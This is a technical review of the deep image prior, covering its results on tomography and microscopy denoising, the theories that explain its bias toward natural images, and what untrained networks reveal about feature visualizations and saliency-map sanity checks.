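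PSNR understates one advantage of training because, like any pixel-by-pixel measure, it favours blurred images. Some trained networks invent convincing fine detail, such as fur or leaves. Ulyanov and colleagues acknowledge that a method that has seen no high-resolution images cannot do this.

The method did particularly well at inpainting. With half the pixels missing at random, it averaged 33.5 dB over 11 images, compared with 31.2 dB for convolutional sparse coding, which builds an image from a small number of patterns. That method also learned its patterns from the damaged image alone. The deep image prior also removed overlaid text almost perfectly. It could fill some large holes by continuing the surrounding texture, but Ulyanov and colleagues did not expect it to restore content such as a missing part of a face, which requires knowing what faces look like.

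### Tomography in 2026

Restoration methods trained on large datasets have since improved, and the deep image prior is now most useful where clean images are scarce, as in medical and industrial scanning. Arridge, Denker and colleagues (2026) tested it on real X-ray measurements of a walnut in *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction*. They used only 60 viewing angles and 128 detector pixels, which gave 7,680 measurements for an image of 501×501 pixels, or about one measurement for every 33 unknowns. They compared the result with a reconstruction from a far more complete scan.

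The table gives PSNR at the best moment of each run, at the moment chosen by an automatic stopping rule, and after 10,000 steps:

| Method | Best | Automatic stop | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image prior | 28.58 | 26.10 | 17.55 |
| With a rough reconstruction as z | 28.61 | 28.04 | 17.61 |
| With a total variation penalty | 28.40 | 27.52 | 26.32 |
| With a trained denoiser | 30.98 | 30.97 | 30.97 |

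Total variation alone scored 26.88 dB. The plain deep image prior beat this by 1.7 dB at its best point during fitting, but a user without the reference image could not have known when to stop. With the automatic rule, it fell 0.8 dB behind total variation. That comparison favored total variation, because Arridge and colleagues used the reference image to choose the strength of its penalty. All these results come from a single slice of one walnut and one random seed, so small differences mean little.

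Adding the penalty to the deep image prior barely changed its best score but prevented most of the later decline. Applying the trained denoiser to the network's output at intervals during the fitting helped more. The result was 2.4 dB better than the plain method's best and hardly depended on when the run stopped. Training on other images therefore still helped, even though they did not include this walnut, but it means the combined method is no longer untrained.

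### Microscopy in 2026

Fluorescence microscopes produce noisy images because biologists keep exposures short to avoid damaging living cells. In *Automating Parameter Selection in Deep Image Prior for Fluorescence Microscopy Image Denoising*, Meyer, Wissel and colleagues (2026) applied the deep image prior to these images, first with the original settings and then with settings chosen for each type of image.

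To choose the settings, they tried 2,100 combinations of depth, width, skip connections and number of steps on 110 calibration images with clean references. For each pairing of microscope and specimen, they recorded the combination that worked best on average and used it for new images of the same kind. On 55 validation images, the original settings averaged 31.90 dB and the transferred settings 34.99 dB. Choosing the best combination for each image, which again requires the clean reference, gave 35.56 dB.

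Much of the improvement was on images from widefield microscopes, where the original settings often failed to remove most of the noise. For widefield images of mitochondria in the main test collection, the noisy input scored 27.77 dB, the original settings 28.51 and the transferred settings 33.81. Widefield images often needed only 300 to 500 steps, so the original 1,800 would have been enough for the network to fit the noise. Some images from other microscopes needed as many as 2,900 steps.

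The transferred settings also beat a denoiser designed for fluorescence images in most tests. On images of small protein-coated pits in cell membranes, however, that denoiser scored 32.26 dB, the original deep image prior 29.97 dB and the transferred version 27.44 dB. Settings that work well on one collection of images can therefore worsen results on another.

When pairs of noisy and clean microscope images exist, networks trained on them are still clearly better. Based on published results, Meyer and colleagues report a gap of 2 to 3 dB on the main collection and up to 5 dB on another. At 5 dB, the trained networks leave about a third as much squared error.

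The transferred version also depends partly on a dataset. Its weights are fitted to one noisy image, but its settings were chosen using 110 images with clean references. Choosing among 2,100 combinations of settings adds only about 11 bits of information, far less than training normally puts into a network's weights, but the 3 dB gain shows that the choice can still make a large difference.

### What the method costs

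A trained network restores a new image in a single pass. With the deep image prior, as Mataev and colleagues point out, fitting the network is how the image is restored, so the whole optimization must run again for every image. In 2017, this took several minutes on a graphics processor. With the transferred settings for microscopy, fitting ran about three times faster than with the original ones, but the search that produced those settings took 33 days.

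Starting from pretrained weights can also shorten a run. Arridge and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct synthetic pictures of ellipses, then fitted it to the walnut. It started at about 24 dB, compared with 6 dB from random weights, and overfitted less. However, its best score was about 0.6 dB lower, and the network is no longer untrained.

Architecture matters as much as the number of steps. On the benchmark with real camera noise, the hourglass network scored 41.95 dB, a standard U-Net 35.05 dB and a ResNet 31.95 dB. The U-Net is similar in shape to the hourglass network but has much wider skip connections, which Ulyanov and colleagues suspect let it fit the noise too quickly. They suspect that the ResNet, which lacks such connections, fitted the image too slowly. All three networks are convolutional, so convolution alone does not ensure a good prior.

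No single design is best for every task. Skip connections improved almost every configuration that Meyer and colleagues tried for denoising, but Ulyanov and colleagues found them highly detrimental for filling large holes. One likely reason is that a denoiser has an observed value at every pixel and benefits from a direct route for fine detail, while the middle of a large hole can only be filled using distant information, which passes through the coarser levels. Users therefore have to choose an architecture by experience or search. It is clear in advance which features a total variation penalty will favour, but Arridge and colleagues note that no comparable mathematical description exists for the effects of a network's depth, activation function or upsampling method.

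## Explanations of the deep image prior and their limits

No complete theory links a network's design to the images that the deep image prior restores, but researchers can solve the fitting problem exactly if they simplify it by treating the network's output as a linear function of its weights. *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems* (Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reviews this simplification, which works best for networks with very many channels, where each weight has to move only slightly from its random starting value.

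### Fast and slow patterns

Let J be the table of derivatives showing how much each output pixel changes when each weight changes. In the linear approximation, J keeps its starting value throughout. For denoising, a step of gradient descent with step size η then changes the output from x to

x + ηK(y − x), with K = JJᵀ

where y is the noisy image. K is called the neural tangent kernel. Its eigenvectors are image-sized patterns that the network fits independently of one another. Each step multiplies the remaining error along a pattern by 1 − ηs, where s is the pattern's eigenvalue (a squared singular value of J). After t steps, the fraction (1 − ηs)ᵗ remains. With η = 0.5, the network has fitted these shares of two patterns:

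| Steps | Fast pattern (s = 1) | Slow pattern (s = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.3% |

If the photograph lies mostly along fast patterns and the noise mostly along slow ones, the output is nearly clean after 10 steps and nearly matches the noisy image after 1,000. Suppose the clean image has energy 100 along one fast pattern, and the noise has average energy 1 along that pattern and along each of 99 slow ones. The noisy image then has an expected squared error of 100. If the network starts from a blank output, its expected squared error is 25.3 after one step, 1.1 after six and 98.7 after 1,000.

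The best step to stop at depends on the image. Alkhouri and colleagues denoised four photographs of cats with the same network, starting weights and input, and each photograph reached its best score at a different step. In the linear account, K was the same in all four runs, so the differences come from how each photograph's energy is spread over the patterns.

They also compared the linear formula with a real network of three 256-channel convolutional layers that denoised a one-dimensional square wave. The two gave very similar scores throughout the fitting. The largest eigenvalue of K was over 4,000 times the smallest, and with 15 hidden layers the ratio exceeded 10¹⁰. The comparison was an easy test for the theory, because the signal was small and the fitting used plain gradient descent, while the deep image prior normally uses Adam.

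The linear account also shows when the network can fill in missing measurements. The earlier toy network, with its single weight, can make only multiples of (0.5, 0.4), so it completes an observed first pixel of 1 as (1, 0.8). This is correct if the true image is (1, 0.8) but wrong if it is (1, 0.5). More generally, Alkhouri and colleagues show that recovery from noise-free measurements is exact if the network can produce the true image but cannot produce any part of it that the measurements don't capture. A network that can produce every image meets these conditions only if the measurements capture the whole true image.

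### Low frequencies first

The linear account doesn't determine which patterns the network fits quickly. According to the spectral-bias explanation, they are the low spatial frequencies, where photographs have most of their energy. In *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, Chakrabarty and Maji (2019) tested this on a signal made of two sine waves, with 5 and 50 cycles. A ten-layer convolutional network fitted the 5-cycle wave after 45 steps and the 50-cycle wave after 151. When they replaced the convolutions with fully connected layers, the errors for both waves fell together, whatever the network's depth or width.

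In their best test, they added low-frequency noise, which should defeat the method, to two photographs with a lot of fine detail. After 20 steps, the network had fitted the noise but not the detail, and after 500 it had fitted everything, so it never output the clean image. When stopped early, the deep image prior therefore removes whatever the network fits slowly, whether that is noise or fine detail in the photograph.

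In *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, Shi, Mettes and colleagues (2021) followed the same process in photographs. They divided the Fourier amplitudes of the output by those of the damaged image and averaged the ratios within each of five frequency bands. In denoising, inpainting and the removal of JPEG artifacts, the ratios approached 1 sooner and more closely in the low bands than in the high ones. The measure ignores phase, so a ratio of 1 does not prove that the pattern at that frequency is in the right place.

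Spectral bias depends on a convolutional network's depth and width, though. In Chakrabarty and Maji's one-dimensional tests, networks separated the two frequencies more as depth increased and less as width increased. With 1,280 channels per layer, the network generally fitted the higher-frequency wave first.

Another explanation is that the network is biased toward images of low rank. An image has low rank if it is the sum of a few patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row, as in a plaid. Alkhouri and colleagues prove a result like this for an image written as X = UUᵀ. If U starts extremely small and follows the gradient continuously, X reaches the solution with the smallest sum of singular values among those that fit the measurements. The proof requires measurement matrices that are symmetric and commute, and its model is a two-layer linear network, which differs considerably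 from an hourglass network with rectifiers.

Shuffling the order of an image's rows and columns could help separate the low-rank and spectral-bias explanations, because it leaves the rank and singular values unchanged but turns smooth regions into high frequencies. The network should fit the shuffled image as easily as the original if low rank is what matters, but more slowly if spectral bias is. The shuffled photograph used by Ulyanov and colleagues can't settle this, because they moved every pixel independently, which generally raises the rank as well.

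### Where the smoothness comes from

In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019) proved that the output of a random convolutional network fed with white noise, before any fitting, approaches a Gaussian process as the number of channels grows. In this limit, any set of pixels has a joint Gaussian distribution, and the correlation between two pixels depends only on the offset between them.

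If the network does not resize its feature maps, the same formula describes how each rectified layer changes the correlation between two pixels and how a random layer changes the cosine of the angle between two patches. Any two different pixels of white noise have a correlation of 0. Under this formula, the correlation rises to 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two, however far apart the pixels are. With a sigmoid nonlinearity, it stays at 0.

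In this limit, random convolutions alone do not make neighbouring pixels more alike than distant ones, and the rectifier adds only a random overall brightness. At ordinary widths, a particular set of filters does correlate neighbouring outputs, but the correlations vary with each random draw of the filters.

Upsampling makes neighbouring pixels similar. To double the length of a row, bilinear interpolation in effect inserts a zero after every value and applies the fixed filter (½, 1, ½). If the enlarged row should contain a wave that repeats every 8 pixels, the zeros add an unwanted wave that repeats every 2⅔ pixels. The filter keeps 85% of the desired wave's amplitude but only 15% of the unwanted wave's. Cheng and colleagues found that networks with upsampling produced correlations over longer distances even from white noise. Chakrabarty and Maji found that enlarging by a factor of 32 instead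 of 4 gave a smoother image after 500 steps.

As Cheng and colleagues increased the number of channels from 16 to 512, the network's score on a 64×64 image with missing pixels approached that of the matching Gaussian process. That process also did better than one with a standard Gaussian-shaped correlation, which dies out sooner. This supports the theory for a small network with two levels of upsampling. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether deeper networks behave the same way, and bilinear upsampling does not strictly satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

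A Gaussian process also fills in a missing pixel with a weighted average of the known pixels. The weights depend only on the pixels' positions, so it can't give less weight to pixels across an edge. If a deep network treats edges differently, something outside this theory must explain why.

### The deep decoder

The deep decoder of Heckel and Hand has no learned spatial filters at all. *Deep Decoder* (2018) calls it non-convolutional and reports that it represents images about as compactly as wavelet thresholding, which keeps only the largest wavelet coefficients. Jagatap and Hegde (2019), in *Algorithmic guarantees for Inverse Imaging with Untrained Network Priors*, write each of its layers as

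Z′ = U max(0, ZW)

The weights W mix the channels at each position, as a 1×1 convolution does, and the fixed operation U enlarges the result. Only W is fitted to the image. Neighbouring positions affect each other only through U.

Such a network can still produce sharp edges. Suppose two channels contain the smooth ramps (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1) and (−1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5). The rectifier turns them into (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5). Mixing these with weights 2 and −2 gives the step (0, 0, 0, 1, 1).

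The deep decoder also has fewer weights than the image has pixel values. With 128 channels and five layers of this kind, plus a final mixing step to three colours, it would have 82,304 weights, about a tenth as many as the values in a 512×512 colour image. A linear model with that many weights would fit only about 10% of the energy of pure noise, however long the fitting ran. The deep decoder isn't linear, but this gives a rough idea of why, according to Jagatap and Hegde, it needs no early stopping. Shi and colleagues note that its restoration quality is lower as a result.

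Chakrabarty and Maji's denoising scores help show whether convolution is needed. They tested networks on nine reduced photographs and recorded the best score each network reached at any step. Their coordinate network takes a pixel's position and outputs its brightness, using the same weights for every pixel.

| Network | Fitted spatial filters? | Same weights at every position? | Best PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
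| Deep image prior | yes | yes | 27.47 |
| Coordinate network | no | yes | 27.58 |
| Fully connected encoder-decoder, 128 units | no | no | 20.54 |
| Fully connected encoder-decoder, 2,048 units | no | no | 19.17 |

The coordinate network matched the deep image prior without any spatial filters, although it fitted fine detail far more slowly. The deep decoder has a similar structure, but its inputs are smooth feature maps from upsampling instead of coordinates. Both networks apply the same function at every position to inputs that vary smoothly across the image. That combination seems to be enough for useful restoration, even without learned 3×3 filters. Whether the deep decoder counts as convolutional depends partly on the definition, since a 1×1 convolution shares its weights across positions and upsampling is itself a fixed convolution.

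For a two-layer deep decoder, Heckel and Soltanolkotabi turned this into a theorem. As Alkhouri and colleagues restate it, the fast patterns are close to low-frequency waves, and the eigenvalues s₁, s₂, … fall geometrically. If m measurements are random weighted sums of all the pixels, the restored image x̂ satisfies, with high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖² ≤ C (Σ ⟨wᵢ, x⟩²/sᵢ) (Σ sᵢ over i > 2m/3)

where the wᵢ are the patterns and C is a constant. If each eigenvalue is 10% smaller than the one before, 30 extra measurements reduce the last factor to about an eighth. But the same amount of energy adds about 34,000 times more to the middle factor along the 100th pattern than along the first. The guarantee is therefore strong for smooth images and weak for images with sharp detail. It covers random Gaussian measurements only, so it does not apply directly to denoising or inpainting.

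Jagatap and Hegde prove that a different fitting procedure recovers an image from Gaussian measurements if a deep decoder can produce the image exactly, though a small decoder can only approximate real photographs. For a two-layer decoder, the required number of measurements is proportional to the number of weights times the logarithm of the number of pixels. Scarlett and colleagues give a similar requirement for sparse images, with the number of nonzero values in place of the number of weights.

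### The optimizer and similar patches

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the deep image prior exploits similar patches within an image, as non-local means and BM3D do. The linear account with plain gradient descent cannot explain this behaviour. A filter that averages similar patches, such as the windows of a building, has to depend on where those patches are, but K depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the random input z, which are all fixed before the method uses the noisy image.

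K could depend on the image if J changed during fitting or if z were a version of the image. In the walnut experiment, using a rough reconstruction as z made little difference to the best score.

Adam also makes the fitting depend on the image, because it scales each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent gradients. If two pixels are each controlled by their own weight, with derivatives of 1 and 0.1, their values of s are 1 and 0.01. When both start with the same error, plain gradient descent moves the first pixel 100 times as far as the second. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so the first pixel moves only 10 times as far. Adam therefore weakens the preference for the fast pattern, even though the architecture and starting weights are the same.

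Cheng and colleagues provide direct evidence that the fitting procedure matters. They kept the hourglass network and replaced ordinary gradient descent with Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to every weight update and pulls the weights slightly towards zero. Under suitable conditions, the weights then wander among values that are plausible given the noisy image, and the method averages the resulting outputs. These are the mean scores on nine photographs:

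| Fitting procedure | PSNR |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, stopped near its best point | 28.08 |
| The same, with output averaging | 29.10 |
| The same, with output averaging and noise added to z | 30.33 |
| Langevin sampling, no early stopping | 30.81 |

Sampling beat plain gradient descent by 2.7 dB with the same architecture. Averaging appears to account for part of this gain (second row). Pulling the weights towards zero without the random noise still led to overfitting. The main drawback of sampling is time, since it took about 20,000 steps.

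### Preventing overfitting and choosing when to stop

Other remedies change the network or the loss. Shi and colleagues limited how strongly each layer can amplify small differences in its input, which keeps the network from fitting high frequencies beyond a certain level. They also used upsampling with an adjustable blur, because bilinear upsampling smooths so much that the network is slow to fit useful detail. They report that with these changes, quality no longer declined as fitting continued.

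Penalties can have a similar effect, as total variation did in the walnut experiment. Alkhouri and colleagues describe Self-Guided DIP, which fits the input z as well as the weights. It averages the outputs for several noisy copies of z and penalizes the difference between this average and z.

A stopping rule leaves the network as it is and tries to detect the best step. The variance rule measures how much the output has varied over a recent window of steps and stops where this variation is lowest. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, point out that this minimum can come much too early on images with a lot of fine detail. Their alternative treats stopping as a validation problem. If there were a second photograph of the same scene with independent noise, the mean squared difference between that photograph and the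 network's output would, on average, equal the true error plus a constant, so the step with the smallest difference would be very close to the best one.

Since there is normally only one noisy image, Huang and colleagues construct a substitute in three ways:

- For colour images, they find the two most similar colour channels and compare the network's output in one with the noisy data in the other.
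- For greyscale images, they hide about 2% of the pixels from the fitting and measure the error there.
- For more difficult noise, they make two copies of the image with extra noise, fit the network to the original and one copy, and compare the output with the other copy. They usually judge this by the frequencies in the difference.

The substitute must not share too much noise with the image used for fitting. In the simplified model, if the shared noise has a tenth of the energy of the unshared noise, the rule stops the fitting when the network has fitted about 9% of the noise. Comparing colour channels would work less well if a camera's processing spread the same noise across all of them.

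In the tests below, both rules chose a step from the same fitting runs. The figures show how far each choice fell short of the best step, in decibels:

| Images and damage | Variance rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Urban100 photographs, Gaussian noise | 2.75 | 0.18 (colour channels) |
| T2-20 medical images, Gaussian noise | 2.67 | 0.16 (hidden pixels) |
| PD20 medical images, Poisson noise | 2.93 | 4.49 (hidden pixels) |
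| T2-20 medical images, Poisson noise | 6.41 | 1.42 (extra noisy copies) |
| Urban10 photographs, 70% of pixels missing, Gaussian noise | 3.21 | 2.22 (colour channels) |

The new rules are usually much better, but hiding pixels can fail with Poisson noise, whose strength depends on brightness. Users therefore still need to know roughly what kind of noise they have, though not its exact strength. Inpainting with most of the pixels missing also remains difficult.

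### A guarantee for training with inertia

In optimizers with inertia, such as Adam, each step partly continues the previous one. Buskulic, Fadili and Quéau (2025), in *Implicit Regularization of the Deep Inverse Prior Trained with Inertia*, prove that inertia can speed up the fitting. Let a be the product of the smallest nonzero singular values of J at the start and of the measurement operator. Apart from constant factors, the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−at/2) with inertia, compared with exp(−a²t/4) in their earlier bound for gradient descent in continuous time. For a = 0.1, the guaranteed rate is 20 times faster. The proof does not cover Adam, and the version of their method that runs in discrete steps has a weaker guarantee.

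The theorem assumes a fully connected network, a squared-error loss and a smooth activation function, which excludes the rectifier. The network's starting weights must also be well conditioned. For a two-layer network, Buskulic and colleagues ensure this with a width of order n³ + nm², where n is the number of pixels and m the number of measurements. For a 32×32 greyscale image, n³ is about a billion.

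To bound the error in the image itself, they also assume that the measurements can detect every small change the network could make to the image near the solution. This assumption is hard to satisfy when measurements are missing, because such a wide network can change the image in very many ways.

The guarantee is not very informative about denoising. It shows that the output eventually comes within twice the noise's magnitude of the clean observation, but the noisy image is already closer than that. The theorem is more informative about when incomplete measurements determine the image. It does not explain why a convolutional network removes noise.

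### Architecture, optimizer and stopping time

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the architecture. Chakrabarty and Maji's fully connected encoder-decoders scored 7 to 8 dB lower than the deep image prior even at their best step, so poor stopping times cannot explain the gap. Results for the coordinate network and the deep decoder suggest that shared weights and a source of smoothness matter more than spatial filters.

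The optimizer determines how strongly the network's bias toward certain images affects the result. Switching the fitting procedure to Langevin sampling can gain almost 3 dB with the same network. It is less clear how much the usual method's performance depends on Adam in particular, because most of the theory covers plain gradient descent.

How much early stopping matters depends on the task. In denoising, a network with enough weights eventually reproduces the noisy image, so its architecture has no effect on the final result. Stopping early prevents this, as does using Langevin sampling or a network with too few weights to fit the noise. When some pixels are missing and the rest are free of noise, the architecture still determines how the network fills the gaps, however long the fitting runs.

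## Feature visualizations and saliency maps of untrained networks

An untrained generator can make an image look more natural without containing any information about what the image shows. This helps with restoring photographs, but it makes it harder to study trained networks through pictures. A feature visualization is an image optimized to activate a chosen unit, channel or direction in a network. A saliency map marks the pixels of an existing image that are important for the network's output. Researchers use both to show what a network has learned, but both can look meaningful even when the network is untrained.

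### Making a feature visualization

The basic method is gradient ascent on an image. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) writes the quantity to maximize as

f(x) = a(x)·v

where a(x) is the list of activations in some layer and v selects a unit or a direction. Starting from noise, the optimizer repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises f, while the network's weights stay fixed. Jarrett and colleagues used the same procedure when they found faint gratings for random filters.

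Without further help, the result often looks like noise even though it activates the unit strongly. Researchers therefore add aids that favour legible images, and these aids shape the picture whether or not the unit has learned anything. Suppose a unit's output is w·x, where x is a long row of pixels and the weights w are Gaussian noise. Among inputs of a fixed strength, the one that activates the unit most is a scaled copy of w, which looks like static. With a smoothness penalty, the optimizer might instead maximize

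w·x − ½‖x‖² − ½λ Σ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)²

For λ = 10, a wave in w that repeats every 32 pixels keeps 72% of its amplitude, while one that repeats every two pixels keeps 2%, so the static turns into smooth bumps.

Random jitter has a similar effect. It shifts the image slightly before each step, so only patterns that still activate the unit after a shift can build up. If shifts of zero and one pixel occur equally often, the two-pixel wave cancels completely and an eight-pixel wave keeps 92% of its amplitude.

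With Fourier parametrization, the optimizer adjusts wave amplitudes instead of pixel values. This alone doesn't change plain gradient ascent, because the Fourier transform preserves distances. The benefit comes from treating frequencies differently. For example, if the method divides each coefficient by its frequency, equal gradients change a wave of frequency 10 a hundred times less than a wave of frequency 1.

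A learned generator is a much stronger aid. The optimizer searches over the inputs of a network trained to produce photographs, so the result tends to look like a photograph whichever unit it activates.

The finished picture therefore depends on the trained weights, the architecture and the image prior that the method adds. In the example, the soft bumps came from random weights and a penalty. The stripes that best activate a square-pooling unit come from its architecture, and its random weights determine their frequency.

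### One classifier, three priors

Ulyanov and colleagues changed the prior used to invert AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and kept its trained weights fixed. They searched for an image that produces the same activations as a photograph. Because a classifier discards information, many images meet this condition, and some look nothing like photographs. Researchers therefore restrict the search to natural-looking images, called natural pre-images. Earlier work used a total variation penalty for this. Another method trained a second network to turn AlexNet's activations back into pictures. Ulyanov and colleagues instead used the deep image prior, with its untrained generator.

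They compared the three methods on all five convolutional layers and the three fully connected ones. The untrained generator gave much clearer pictures than total variation, especially for the first two fully connected layers, where its pictures were often still recognizable while total variation left noise. They also found the generator's pictures more informative than the trained inverter's, which tended towards an average of plausible images.

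AlexNet's weights were the same in every case, so the extra realism came from the generator. The pictures could still be accurate, because a better prior can rule out images that match the activations only by accident. But the generator favours clean outlines and continuous surfaces, so AlexNet may not have stored the ones that appear in a reconstruction. Ulyanov and colleagues judged the pictures by eye. A stricter comparison would also check that all three matched AlexNet's activations equally closely.

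The untrained generator has one advantage over the trained inverter as a diagnostic tool. It has not been trained on other photographs, so it cannot use them to fill in a plausible eye or wheel.

### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of a class score S with respect to the image, ∂S/∂x. It shows how much a small change to each pixel would change the score. For a linear model with S = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the map is (3, −2) for every image. On a deep network the gradient usually looks noisy, so researchers have devised variations that give cleaner maps.

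Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, in steps from the output layer to the input. After each step they recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original map. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They also tested smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

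| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂S/∂x | map changes |
| GradCAM | weights the last convolutional feature maps by their average gradients and adds them up | map changes |
| Gradient × input | multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value | outline remains, signs change |
| Integrated gradients | averages gradients between a blank image and the photograph, then multiplies by the difference between the two | outline remains, signs change |
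| Guided backpropagation | computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each rectifier | almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | almost no change |

An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to some saliency maps. The outline of a bird in a saliency map is already present in the photograph, so a viewer may be wrong to take it as evidence that the network recognized the bird.

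In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled set, which they could reach only by memorizing it. On new images, the networks did no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation still marked most of each digit as relevant.

Whether a saliency method passes depends partly on how one compares two maps. For integrated gradients on Inception v3, the correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the correlation between absolute values stayed high. GradCAM counted as passing, but its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed about as high as those of guided backpropagation.

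### Why random weights give recognizable pictures

Multiplying by the input explains some of these outlines. Take a row of five pixels from a digit on a black background, (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), and two sets of random gradients:

```
gradients                          gradient × input
 0.3  -0.8   0.5  -0.2   0.9       0   0   0.5  -0.2   0
-0.6   0.1  -0.4   0.7   0.2       0   0  -0.4   0.7   0
```

Both products mark the same two pixels, although their signs differ. A display of absolute values therefore shows the digit for any network whatsoever.

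The plain gradient can also trace edges without training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3×3 filter, a rectifier and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel adds up the filter weights from the positions that cover it and have passed the rectifier. We can apply this to the random filter in the first worked example, whose column sums were −0.6, −0.7 and 0.9, and an image with brightness 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right. The filter gives negative responses on both uniform sides, which the rectifier blocks, and positive ones at the two positions that straddle the edge. Away from the top and bottom borders, every row of the map looks like this:

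```
brightness   0.1    0.1    0.1    1     1     1
gradient     0     -0.6   -1.3    0.2   0.9   0
```

The map marks only the edge. Other random filters can give a nonzero gradient on uniform regions, but it is constant there and changes at the edge.

For guided backpropagation, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found a different reason in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They derived it for a random network with one convolutional layer, a rectifier and a fully connected layer. Suppose an image patch is (1, 0) and the layer has four random filters: (0.5, −0.2), (−0.3, 0.8), (0.9, 0.4) and (−0.6, −0.7). Only the first and third respond positively and pass the rectifier. Their average is (0.7, 0.1), which points in nearly the same direction as the patch. With many Gaussian filters, the average of those that pass points along the patch.

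An ordinary gradient multiplies each of these filters by a random weight from the next layer. Positive and negative weights are equally common, so the filters largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, the cancellation stops, and the patch reappears. Nie and colleagues conclude that, with enough filters, the map approximates the input image whichever class score it starts from. (In this calculation every patch returns at the same strength, however faint it was, so the copy would have flattened contrast.)

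This effect depends on small filters, because their few weights average out quickly. In a convolutional network, 64 random 7×7 filters gave a better picture than 70,000 hidden units in a fully connected network, even though the fully connected network's input was only 64×64 pixels. Each fully connected unit had 12,288 incoming weights, compared with 147 for a colour filter. Overlap between patches probably helps too, since the filters moved two pixels at a time and most pixels lay in about a dozen patches.

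In deeper networks, training does affect guided backpropagation maps somewhat. In VGG-16 with random weights, the map reproduced every fine detail of a photograph of a cat, but with trained weights it lost much of the background. Nie and colleagues then loaded trained weights up to a given layer and left the rest random. The map lost more background as they added trained convolutional layers, but adding trained fully connected layers made almost no difference. The method therefore shows something about which patches the learned filters let through, but very little about how the network chooses a class. When a tiny alteration made the trained network classify a panda as a "busby", the guided map barely changed, while the plain gradient changed considerably.

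### The dispute over the randomization test

The test by Adebayo and colleagues gave practitioners a reason to reject some popular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the test images had confounded the result. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing else, and an ImageNet photograph usually has one object near the middle. A trained network should respond mainly to that object, and a random network may too, so their maps can look alike even if the saliency method is sensitive to the weights.

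They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that a random one would not. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each picture joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and both objects for the random ones.

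These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on learned weights, but they don't show that its maps of ordinary photographs do. If random and trained networks produce the same map of a bird, the map is not evidence that the trained network learned about birds, whatever the reason for the match. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed their version.

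Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, attacked the practice of ranking methods by how much their maps change. Noise gets an excellent score. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between two maps in a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For two unrelated noise maps, σ_AB is about zero. If C is 0.001 and each variance is 0.05, the factor is about 0.01, close to the lowest similarity possible without negative correlation. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would therefore seem extremely sensitive to the weights. Plain gradients are noisy, which may account for part of their success.

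The other problem is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers trained. If those layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, no random layers above them can make the lake relevant. Large activations also tend to stay important. Suppose two channels feed a unit through random Gaussian weights, and one is three times as active as the other. When the more active channel's contribution is positive, the other channel's contribution exceeds it only about 10% of the time, or 3% if the activity ratio is ten. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure. Residual connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so the explanation should have stayed similar.

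They supported this with a test that keeps the network intact. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the regions that a map ranked highest, one after another, and recorded how fast the class score fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomization test. But blurring removes edges and texture, which most classifiers need, so an edge detector might also have scored well. The comparison did not include one. A map that marks regions affecting the answer is still useful, even if training had little influence on which regions it marks.

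Binder and colleagues accept that random weights should change an explanation, and they recommend using the test as a yes-or-no check. They also suggest randomizing from the bottom up, which removes the strongly activated features first.

Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the test with two variants, which they developed further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Smooth MPRT (the initials stand for model parameter randomization test) averages the maps for several noisy copies of the image before comparing them. Efficient MPRT avoids comparing the maps pixel by pixel. It randomizes the whole network at once and measures the relative rise in the map's complexity:

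(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

Here ξ is the entropy of the values in the map, which is low when most values are alike. If it rises from 2 bits to 3, the score is 0.5. An edge detector scores 0. A method that outputs noise also scores 0 on average, which answers one of Binder and colleagues' objections. The variant assumes that a random network should have a more complicated explanation than a trained one. Guided backpropagation might benefit from that assumption, since its maps of random VGG-16 contained background detail that training removed.

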